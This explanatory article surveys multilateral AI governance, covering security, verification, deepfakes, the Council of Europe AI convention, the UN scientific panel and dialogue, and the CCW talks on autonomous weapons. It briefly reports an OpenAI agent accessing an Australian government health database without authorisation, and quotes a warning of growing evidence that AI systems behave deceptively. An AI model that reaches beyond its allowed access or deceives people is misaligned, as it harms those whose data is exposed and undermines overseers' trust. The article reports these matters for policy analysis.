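# Multilateral governance of AI: security, verification, deepfakes and weapons

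## Why states are said to need common rules on AI

Multilateral governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by three or more states to put the building, sale and use of AI systems under common rules. It differs from bilateral governance, which involves only two states, and from national law, which mostly applies within one state's borders. The effort is recent. The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety in November 2023. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva. That September, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five delegations raising it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General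 Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Supporters of common rules on AI argue that some of its problems are too large for any one government. Maria Ressa, a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, "Not one country can actually deal with this technology on its own." Whether that is true depends largely on the problem.

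### Four problems

One reason given is security. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent (a system that carries out many-step tasks without a person directing each step) from the American company OpenAI had accessed an Australian government database of health statistics. Events like this, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm or unauthorised access, are called AI incidents.

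Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A government might promise not to train AI models beyond a certain size, but its rival cannot see from outside what the computers in a data centre are doing.

A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI that falsely shows a real person or event. A person in one country can make a sexual deepfake of someone in a second country and post it on a platform based in a third. Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, told the Geneva meeting that reportedly 99 per cent of deepfakes are sexual and 96 per cent target women and girls. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) gives no source for the figures.

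The last problem is weapons, especially autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that people may soon share battlefield decisions with AI, which he called a "real possibility".

### The instruments, and whom they bind

Governments that want common rules can pick from several kinds of instrument, and the choice largely settles who has to do anything afterwards.

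A treaty is the strongest kind of common rule, but it binds only the states that ratify it. A state first signs the treaty, which mostly signals that it intends to join. It later ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and so formally accepts it as law. Many treaties take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them, so a finished text can go years without binding any state. States discuss autonomous weapons under one such treaty, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

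In the UN General Assembly, every member has one vote and a majority decides most questions, but the Assembly's resolutions, or formal decisions, are generally only recommendations. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) points to two such resolutions, on military AI and on autonomous weapons, which stress that international law applies to military uses of AI. The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind states without their agreement, and it can also impose sanctions and authorise force. Each of its five permanent members has a veto, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* explains. The United States and China, the two states that matter most for advanced AI, are both permanent members, so either can block a decision that would bind it.

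Governments that endorse a declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration that closed the British summit of 2023, make a political commitment but not a legal one. Codes of conduct work in the same way, though some address companies. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, wrote one for organisations that develop advanced AI. A signatory that breaks a declaration or a code loses some of its reputation and may be trusted less in future.

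Engineers, companies and national standards bodies agree on technical standards, such as a common format for recording where an image came from. These standards are voluntary until a law, a contract or a large buyer requires them, and they can then become compulsory for firms that had no part in writing them. This is why governments quarrel over seats on the little-known committees that write them.

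A dialogue binds no one and usually ends in a summary. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the Geneva meeting drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, and its product was the two co-chairs' summary of the discussions and the points on which views were converging. A crisis channel is narrower. It is an agreed line of contact, usually between two states, for use when something has gone wrong, and at most it obliges each side to answer and to pass on certain facts. It can work between governments that agree on nothing else, and the United States and China have made a limited arrangement about AI incidents.

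Treaty conferences and expert groups often work by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no participating state objects. Consensus is a little looser than unanimity, because a government that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it through. The rule helps keep reluctant powers in the negotiations, since no state takes on commitments it has refused. But it also tends to reduce the text to what the most reluctant power will tolerate, as has happened for years in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

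There are few treaties on AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that states will be unable to negotiate and ratify conventions on many AI issues in the short and medium term, and that progress will start with non-binding agreements. It predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and no one in charge.

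### The case for cooperation

The most common argument is that national laws cannot fully protect a state from AI harms that cross borders. A few countries build the most capable systems, but access to many AI models is hard to contain within borders, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. A state can therefore regulate its own developers strictly and still be harmed by systems built elsewhere. It may need only modest cooperation from other states. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked only that the countries leading in AI share information on emerging safety risks and that states create a common framework for managing them (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

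Incompatible rules are a second worry. A label required by one country's law fails if another country's software strips it out, and developers can move their work to the country with the loosest rules. In April 2026 the European Union asked that the Geneva dialogue avoid splitting AI rules into competing systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes*. The Group of 77 (2026), the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, shares the concern. Its May 2026 statement asked for approaches that can work together but insisted that no single model fits all, since common standards may require capacities that many of its members lack. Both sides use the word "interoperability", which obscures the tension between closing the gaps between rules and leaving each country room for its own.

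Another argument for common rules is that all states affected by AI should have a say in how it is governed. Most states have no industry developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, but they will still be affected by it. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from a think tank of developing countries, warns that these countries risk depending on foreign systems trained on their own national data. This argument is more about fairness than danger, and it would hold even if AI were perfectly safe.

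The remaining argument is that a state that shows restraint alone puts itself at a disadvantage. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that nationally enforced standards are a promising way to govern how people use AI, but less promising where developers are racing, because each country then has reason to cut corners, cheat on limits or leave caution to others.

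### Two states and one decision

Arden and Belmont are rival states. Each can restrain its AI programme by keeping training under some limit, or build past that limit. The numbers below are each government's rating of how well it does overall, with Arden's first.

| | Belmont restrains | Belmont builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Arden builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Belmont shows restraint, Arden gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by building. If Belmont builds, Arden gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by building. Whatever Belmont does, Arden does better by building, and the same is true for Belmont. Both build and get 2 each, though both would have preferred the 3 each from joint restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither government is reckless or hostile, and a bare promise does not help, because a government that breaks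 its promise while the other keeps it still gets 4.

Now let the two agree to restrain and let each watch the other. Say that if one cheats, there is a probability *p* that the other detects it in time to build too. The cheat then gets 2. With probability 1 − *p* the cheat gets away with it and collects 4. On average cheating yields

2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*.

Keeping the agreement yields 3, so restraint holds if 3 is at least 4 − 2*p*. This is true when *p* is at least 1/2, meaning that at least half of all cheating is caught in time.

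That threshold depends heavily on the prize. Suppose a lone builder would gain 10 points instead of 4, because a lead in AI turns out to be decisive. Cheating now yields 10 − 8*p*, so *p* must be at least 7/8. In general, for a prize of *G*, *p* must be at least (*G* − 3)/(*G* − 2), which approaches 1 as *G* grows. At a prize of 100, the two states would need to catch about 99 per cent of cheating. So the more decisive a government believes AI will be, the more reliable the inspection it should want before it agrees to stop. How to detect a hidden training run is a separate technical question.

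If Arden learns of the cheating only after Belmont has its lead, that counts as a failure to detect it in time. Detection can keep an agreement going, but to start one, each side must first believe that the other means to restrain itself. If Arden expects Belmont to build from the start, restraining and watching gives Arden 1 + *p* on average. Unless detection is perfect, that is less than the 2 it gets by building.

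The example leaves out third countries, which may bear the harm whatever the two governments decide, and companies with plans of their own. Arden and Belmont choose once, whereas real governments deal with each other year after year and can punish cheating later, which should lower the threshold. But real inspectors raise false alarms, which can wreck an agreement that both sides are honouring, and inspection also reveals some secrets. Most importantly, the example assumes that both governments prefer joint restraint to joint building. A government that expects a race to do more good than harm, or is confident of winning it, would fill in the table differently and find no dilemma.

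### What the governments want

The United States comes close to that last case. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as telling a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that the country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control a technology he expects to be "bigger than the industrial revolution".

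Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that AI has "some bad elements" that need very careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) adds that he has warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. Arden's reasoning is similar. The US government does support some joint texts. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity and called for partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The government objects to common control, especially by a body with universal membership.

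China, by contrast, wants AI governed mainly through the UN. Its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council so in September, and said that exclusive "small circles" of countries would split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the speech, reports that Fu presented the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as the first intergovernmental body for AI. He also called for cross-border emergency response and for humans to keep the final decision in military uses. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that in November he repeated the point about the UN and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security". Most of these demands fall on other states, chiefly that they stop withholding technology. Fu does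 not name a limit that China would accept on its own developers in either account.

The European Union makes the standard case for common rules, partly to promote its own. In its Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it warned of a race to the bottom, offered its experience with risk-based law, which intervenes only where the danger is judged too high, and asked for timely information-sharing and preparation across borders. It also conceded that the political debate is outpacing the evidence, with governments deciding on the basis of projections, advocacy and competitive pressure, which is why it emphasises an independent scientific panel.

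The Group of 77 (2026), speaking together with China in Geneva in July, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group considers the UN the most legitimate forum and says that governance cannot succeed if only the technologically strongest shape it. But it judges success by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, financing and technology. Most of the speech is about capacity-building, with one paragraph on safety. A negotiator who brings a plan for limiting frontier training to such a forum should expect to be asked what developing countries would get in return. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours international limits, acknowledges this in *Global Governance of AI* and predicts that many countries will take part only if they receive a share of the benefits.

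### Objections and replies

An old objection to arms control is that only honest states follow the rules, so they fall behind states that sign and cheat. One reply is that even dishonest states gain nothing from cheating if inspection is good enough to make detection likely. But the record is discouraging. Even Emery-Xu and colleagues, who are sympathetic to international control, find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Great powers have not accepted inspections as invasive as those that the UN's nuclear agency carries out, mostly in regional powers. AI used for hacking poses a further problem, because cyber weapons draw almost all their value from secrecy and would lose it if an inspector counted them. This objection does not rule out common rules, but a limit on frontier AI without verification deserves little confidence.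 The objection has less force against agreements that each side wants to keep anyway, such as a shared file format or a hotline.

Another complaint is that multilateral institutions are too slow. The Stimson Center's *AI on the agenda* notes the irony of a Security Council whose permanent membership reflects the world of 1945 debating technologies that evolve faster than diplomats can reach consensus. Defenders answer that lighter instruments move faster than treaties. They have a point, since the UN's scientific panel of 40 experts produced its first report in three months, but a report does not set rules. A better reply is that waiting has drawbacks too. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which a regulator who acts early does not yet understand the risks, and one who acts late finds the technology already in the hands of people less willing to accept rules. The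 slowness of institutions is a reason to start with measures that will not date quickly, such as a duty to report incidents, and to avoid writing today's technical limits into a treaty that takes a decade to amend.

Some people accept the need for a deal but doubt that it needs so many parties. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Geneva dialogue, told UN News that frontier developers are basically in two countries, the United States and China. The case for a smaller deal is strong for limits on frontier training, because two governments can agree faster than a conference and no agreement would mean much without those two. It is much weaker for the other problems, which involve more countries. The database that OpenAI's agent entered was Australian, and people in any number of countries can make a sexual deepfake or a drone that picks its own target, since neither requires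 a frontier model. Even at the frontier, the AI supply chain has several chokepoints, which give other states some leverage over a deal and some ability to undermine it. The Center on International Cooperation sees coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow US–China arrangement and universal UN processes all advancing at once, which seems more likely than a choice between them.

Finally, critics say that global bodies threaten innovation and sovereignty. Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control of AI are no reason to pause it or to constrain it with new global structures, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. The European Union had already argued in Geneva that rules help the market because nobody will adopt a technology they do not trust. Neither speech offers figures. The American position is awkward because the heads of two leading American developers,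 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, asked governments for safeguards at the same Council meeting.

Sovereignty is harder to argue about because everyone claims it. Helberg's "innovation sovereignty" means the ability to contribute to the next breakthrough, preferably with American partners. Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides* (2026). The EU is building a "sovereign AI ecosystem", and the Group of 77 wants room to set its own policy. Most existing instruments threaten none of these things, because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it and a declaration is not legally binding. The concern becomes serious only with the designs that would do most to reduce the gravest risks. Close inspection of every large data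 centre would be a real intrusion, as would the boldest option that Emery-Xu and colleagues consider, a single international body with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. They argue that such a body would need less monitoring than a system of inspected limits but might erode national sovereignty.

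## General AI agreements that leave out defence

States have negotiated a treaty on AI through the Council of Europe and set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue through the UN. All three deal with AI in general rather than a single use or danger, and all leave out defence. That is a large omission, because a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's.

### A treaty on AI and human rights

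The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and larger, with Britain, Norway and Ukraine among its members. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* names the European Convention on Human Rights as the organisation's best known achievement. In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first binding treaty on AI in general. As a framework convention, it sets out principles and leaves the detail to national laws and perhaps later agreements.

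Suppose a city's welfare office uses an AI system to decide who gets a housing benefit. A state that has joined the convention must ensure that someone documents the system and its use, and that a rejected applicant learns enough to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. The state also needs measures on privacy, equality, accountability and transparency, including ways to identify AI-generated content. It must have a process for finding and reducing risks, with testing "where appropriate" before the office first uses the system and after any significant change.

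Phrases like "where appropriate" appear throughout the text. A state only has to "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. If it considers some use of AI incompatible with human rights, it must assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed, but it does not have to impose one.

The convention's rules for private firms are looser still. If the welfare office hired a company to run its system, the same duties would apply, because firms acting for public authorities count as public. But when a bank uses AI to turn down loans on its own account, the state need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. On signing or ratifying, the state declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private firms in full or take "other appropriate measures", and it can amend the declaration at any time. The same bank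 could therefore face a full set of duties in one state and much lighter ones in another, even though both states comply. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that this lack of clarity makes the law less predictable and endangers the treaty's whole aim, because private firms develop and deploy so much AI.

The convention excludes national defence entirely. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect national security interests, on the understanding that these activities still respect international law and the state's own democratic institutions. According to Opinio Juris, the official explanatory report extends this exemption to any type of entity, so a company building surveillance tools for an intelligence agency would presumably qualify. A state may still choose to apply the convention, and its other human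 rights obligations still hold, so the blog's term "blanket exemption" is slightly too strong. But each government decides, at least at first, which of its activities count as national security.

Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a dangerous frontier model without the convention applying before its release. If an AI agent got into real people's health records during a test, the convention would probably apply to that test, since privacy is one of the rights it protects. The duty to exchange information still applies despite the research exemption, and it covers risks that have arisen in research, though only "as appropriate".

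Enforcement is mostly national. Each party to the AI convention must have an independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources to do the job. Each party must also report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations on how to interpret the text, consider amendments and help parties settle disputes amicably. It has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. Unlike the European Convention on Human Rights, the AI convention has no court of its own.

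The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union were among the first signatories. The convention takes effect only once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. In 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the convention, which is the EU's equivalent of ratifying it (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*, 2025). American ratification looks unlikely while the US government rejects global governance of AI outright. China took no part in the negotiations, so even if every signatory ratified, the treaty would bind only one side of the competition in frontier AI.

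### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's members chose an arrangement with universal membership and almost no duties. In September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, in which they decided to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. They settled the details almost a year later in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

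The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their main job is to write an annual report that pulls together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Under the resolution, the report should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments what is likely to happen but can't recommend policies.

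The Panel must also keep to non-military matters. The drafts that the United Nations published as *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) show that this limit grew during the negotiations. In the second draft, "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. The third draft applied the phrase to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" non-military AI. The fourth draft, dated 17 July 2025, extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and that wording passed in August. The Panel may therefore assess how easily criminals can misuse a model, but not how the same model performs in an army's targeting system. The UN General Assembly's separate resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, excludes civilian AI, so neither text covers one system in both its civilian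 and military roles.

The Secretary-General ran an open call for members and proposed a single list to the Assembly. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that more than 2,600 people applied and that the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital technology office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, UN staff could not serve, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest.

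In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The list would probably have passed without a vote if the United States had not asked for one. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the 193 members did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Lovelace, a US diplomat quoted by the Inquirer, said the country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

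It is hard to see what authority anyone would be ceding to a panel that is not even allowed to make recommendations. Lovelace's other complaint, that the selection was not transparent, is stronger. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a state could not reject just one. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of Russia's nominee, who Ukraine said manages a leading state-owned bank.

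The Panel's independence had already been the main dispute in the negotiations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes that dispute. Its author, Tony Oweke, negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have some say in running the Panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping big technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for American ones. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency", in Oweke's words. On the day of the vote, Britain was still urging the new members to agree on how to write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

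### What the Panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July. The report's main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It covers seven fields, including one on security, technical systems and the environment, and another on information, human rights and democracy.

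Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, gave the starkest warning on security. He also leads the International AI Safety Report, a similar project outside the UN. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that there is growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. He said that as capabilities increase, science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm from AI, whether a system acts alone or malicious people use it. Bengio was describing a lack of assurance rather than predicting disaster, though a government could reasonably find that alarming.

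The report also describes how governments need science to regulate AI well but may miss the chance to act if they wait for firm findings. To partly address this, the Panel has begun to issue short thematic briefs between its annual reports, including one on AI agents in September. Oweke points out that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the reports do.

### The first Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half of the arrangement. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners meet for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. The resolution lists seven topics, including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, compatibility between national rules, human rights and open-source models. Before the first meeting, the United Nations promised that every country would, for the first time, be able to take part in the discussion.

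More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 to discuss AI, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The article found little common ground in the delegations' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law, while the statements of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 did not mention human rights. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in New York in February, so the division exists within the group as well as between it and other states. The division also suggests that the Council of Europe's formula, with human rights as the foundation, would be hard to extend to the whole world.

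The scholars found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. They found more about access to AI for poorer countries, which they think is the only recurring theme that fits the UN's mandate and could lead to commitments.

The Dialogue set no rules and had not been given the power to. In their September summary, the co-chairs conceded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

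The second meeting will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

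### The vote on the Russian draft

In November 2026 Russia brought a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI to the Second Committee, the General Assembly's committee for economic and financial questions. The draft affirmed that the UN should bring countries together on non-military uses of AI for development, and addressed support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026).

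The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant reports 42 abstentions. On either count, more states voted against the draft or abstained than voted for it.

Several of the states that opposed the November text had warmly welcomed the Panel, and their objections were to the text itself. The change from no vote in 2025 to 117–2 in February and 79–57 in November is therefore weak evidence of a collapse in support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before its substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The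 United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, replied that Western states were using pretexts to delay important decisions.

Some other states were more ambivalent. Mexico voted in favour but asked everyone to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Its complaint stems from the resolution, which left travel support for developing countries to voluntary donations.

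The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December. Even if it passes, it will only be a recommendation. The vote matters more as a sign of how hard the next co-chairs will find it to get governments to agree on any text called a common understanding.

### China's organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely seat. By September 2026 China was presenting it as the first intergovernmental body for AI. That description is fair if it means a standing organisation that governments join and that deals only with AI, since the UN's Panel consists of individual experts and its Dialogue is a yearly meeting.

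The Shanghai organisation is hard to reconcile with China's preference for the UN and its warnings about exclusive "small circles" of countries. If it attracts mostly China's existing partners, it would look much like such a circle to other countries. With broad membership, it could become a major source of training and technology for developing countries, many of which want these most from AI governance. The United States is very unlikely to join in either case.

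### Whether talk is enough

Critics say that the UN bodies only talk, and so far they are right. More speeches at the General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI than climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), but no government took on an obligation as a result.

The usual reply is that shared evidence has to come first. When the Panel's report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." Two precedents are the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and its counterpart for biodiversity, which gave governments a common account of the facts. Oweke says the balance they struck between science and politics helped make collective action possible.

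Governments help choose the questions that the IPCC studies, review its drafts and approve its summaries. This slows the work, and a full assessment takes six or seven years, but it also makes the conclusions hard for governments to disown. The AI Panel reports every year, and no government approves its text. It can therefore be quicker and blunter, but governments can more easily ignore results they dislike. For AI, speed probably matters more than making conclusions hard to disown, because a six-year assessment would describe outdated technology.

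The Panel itself warns that clear evidence may arrive too late, so governments have to agree on some things while they are still unsure, rather than wait for evidence before making any rules. The United States objects to the UN having any role, and the split in Geneva between human rights and access to technology is about priorities. These disputes divide governments more than a lack of facts does, and a better report would not settle either of them.

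Shared evidence is most useful to the many governments with no AI laboratories and few experts, which would otherwise depend on what foreign companies tell them. It is much less useful for getting the United States and China to accept limits, because both can study frontier models at home. The "common understandings" due in 2027 will be a fair test of the talks, which will have achieved something if governments can agree on even a short list of priorities.

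### Whether the exemptions were the price of agreement

SecurityWeek says the Council of Europe's exclusions were "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". This is plausible for the clauses on national security and private firms, because both let a reluctant government join without changing much at home. The defence exemption, however, follows from the Council's founding statute of 1949, which puts national defence outside its remit, so it was not open to negotiation.

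In the UN talks, the military exclusion became stricter from draft to draft, and states adopted the final text without a vote. They may have left out defence to secure agreement, although the drafts do not show which states asked for the change. They may also have left it out because other UN forums already deal with weapons, and diplomats tend to protect the mandates of existing talks.

Leaving out defence may have been necessary for agreement, but it was clearly not sufficient, and it did not win much lasting support. The United States let the resolution through in August 2025 but voted against the Panel's members six months later. Russia's draft also left out military uses, and 57 states still opposed it.

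Leaving out defence mainly weakens the oversight of frontier AI, where civilian and military uses are hardest to separate. Developers sell the same models to companies and to armed forces. Under the convention, a government that wants to avoid outside scrutiny of a model has a reason to describe its work on the model as defence or national security. The Panel can still study the civilian version, but not the military use.

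## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

One UN treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), does deal with defence. It restricts particular weapons through protocols, which are separate agreements that its members add one at a time. One protocol bans blinding lasers. The CCW's 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting rules on these weapons, and left open whether the rules will be binding.

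### How a weapon picks its target

An autonomous weapon has sensors, such as a camera, a radar or a radio receiver. Its software compares what they detect with a target profile, a stored description of what the weapon may attack, such as the outline and heat of a tank or the signal of a certain air-defence radar. If the match is close enough, the weapon attacks without anyone approving that particular strike. Whoever launched the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

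A landmine works in a similar but cruder way, with a pressure plate as its sensor and the weight of a footstep as its profile. Newer weapons can search a wide area and distinguish many kinds of object, so it matters far more how well the profile fits the real world.

People play some part in every attack, but their degree of control varies. A drone pilot may watch a video feed and order each strike. Another operator may approve targets that software proposes, or watch the system work with a few seconds to stop it. Navies use guns of this last kind against incoming missiles because a person would aim too slowly. People have the least control over a drone that flies beyond radio contact and can't be recalled, though someone still chose its profile, its search area and when to launch it.

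A weapon can move along this scale mid-flight, for instance when jamming cuts the radio link and the software takes over. A person's presence also does not guarantee much judgement. An operator who approves a target every minute may think less about each one than an officer who studies an area for a day and then launches a single drone at it. The UN talks concern weapons that attack without human intervention, so they do not cover software that only recommends targets.

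### Thirteen years of talks

The CCW's members took up the subject in 2013 and held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member. By 2019 the group had produced 11 guiding principles but no draft rules.

The work became more concrete in November 2023, when the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could end up in a treaty or a voluntary code, which presumably made the task acceptable to governments that want no treaty. Russia objected to the presence of observers at the November meeting, so the members held all of it informally and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest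 common denominator outcomes* describes.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador, chaired the group for the next three years. He wrote a "rolling text" and revised it during 30 days of formal meetings. The members had hoped for a result before the end of 2025, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, but the group needed all of its allotted time. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states had taken that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

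The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a week of cuts to the text. In den Bosch explained one cut in the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful autonomous weapons had used the word "shall", which some delegations rejected because it sounded like a treaty. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened states' existing duties, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations.

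More cuts followed. At a preparatory meeting the next week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Brazil said the report had lost the need for these weapons to be reliable and predictable, the need to trace how people use them, and clear language on bans. Both statements are in the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Both countries still considered the report good enough to negotiate from, as did Human Rights Watch in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

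### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The report's main achievement is a definition, which the group had sought for years. States had disagreed, among other things, over the word "lethal". China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among those that wanted to keep it, because it was in the group's mandate. Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and others replied that the law of war does not classify weapons by whether they kill, and that an autonomous weapon can also injure people or destroy a power station. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists the states on each side. The draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), kept the word but removed most of its effect, because a weapon still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) if its user employs it only to injure people or damage objects.

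A harder dispute was whether to define these weapons by their purpose or by their capabilities. Some delegations proposed defining them by purpose or primary function. Under such a definition, an exporter could have sold a drone as remote-controlled and described its autonomous mode as a backup. The group did not accept those proposals. The United Nations transcript of the session shows that In den Bosch read into the record, shortly before the group adopted the report without a vote, that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition.

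The chair also addressed targets that people have partly chosen. If soldiers tell a weapon to look for any vehicle of a certain class, and the weapon decides which one to hit, it counts as autonomous. He distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the soldiers themselves have identified. A weapon that can attack only such a group presumably falls outside the definition. Soldiers rarely keep the two cases separate, since a formation moves and other vehicles join it, so the distinction will probably cause trouble later. Colombia has asked that future work be based on both the text and the chair's explanations.

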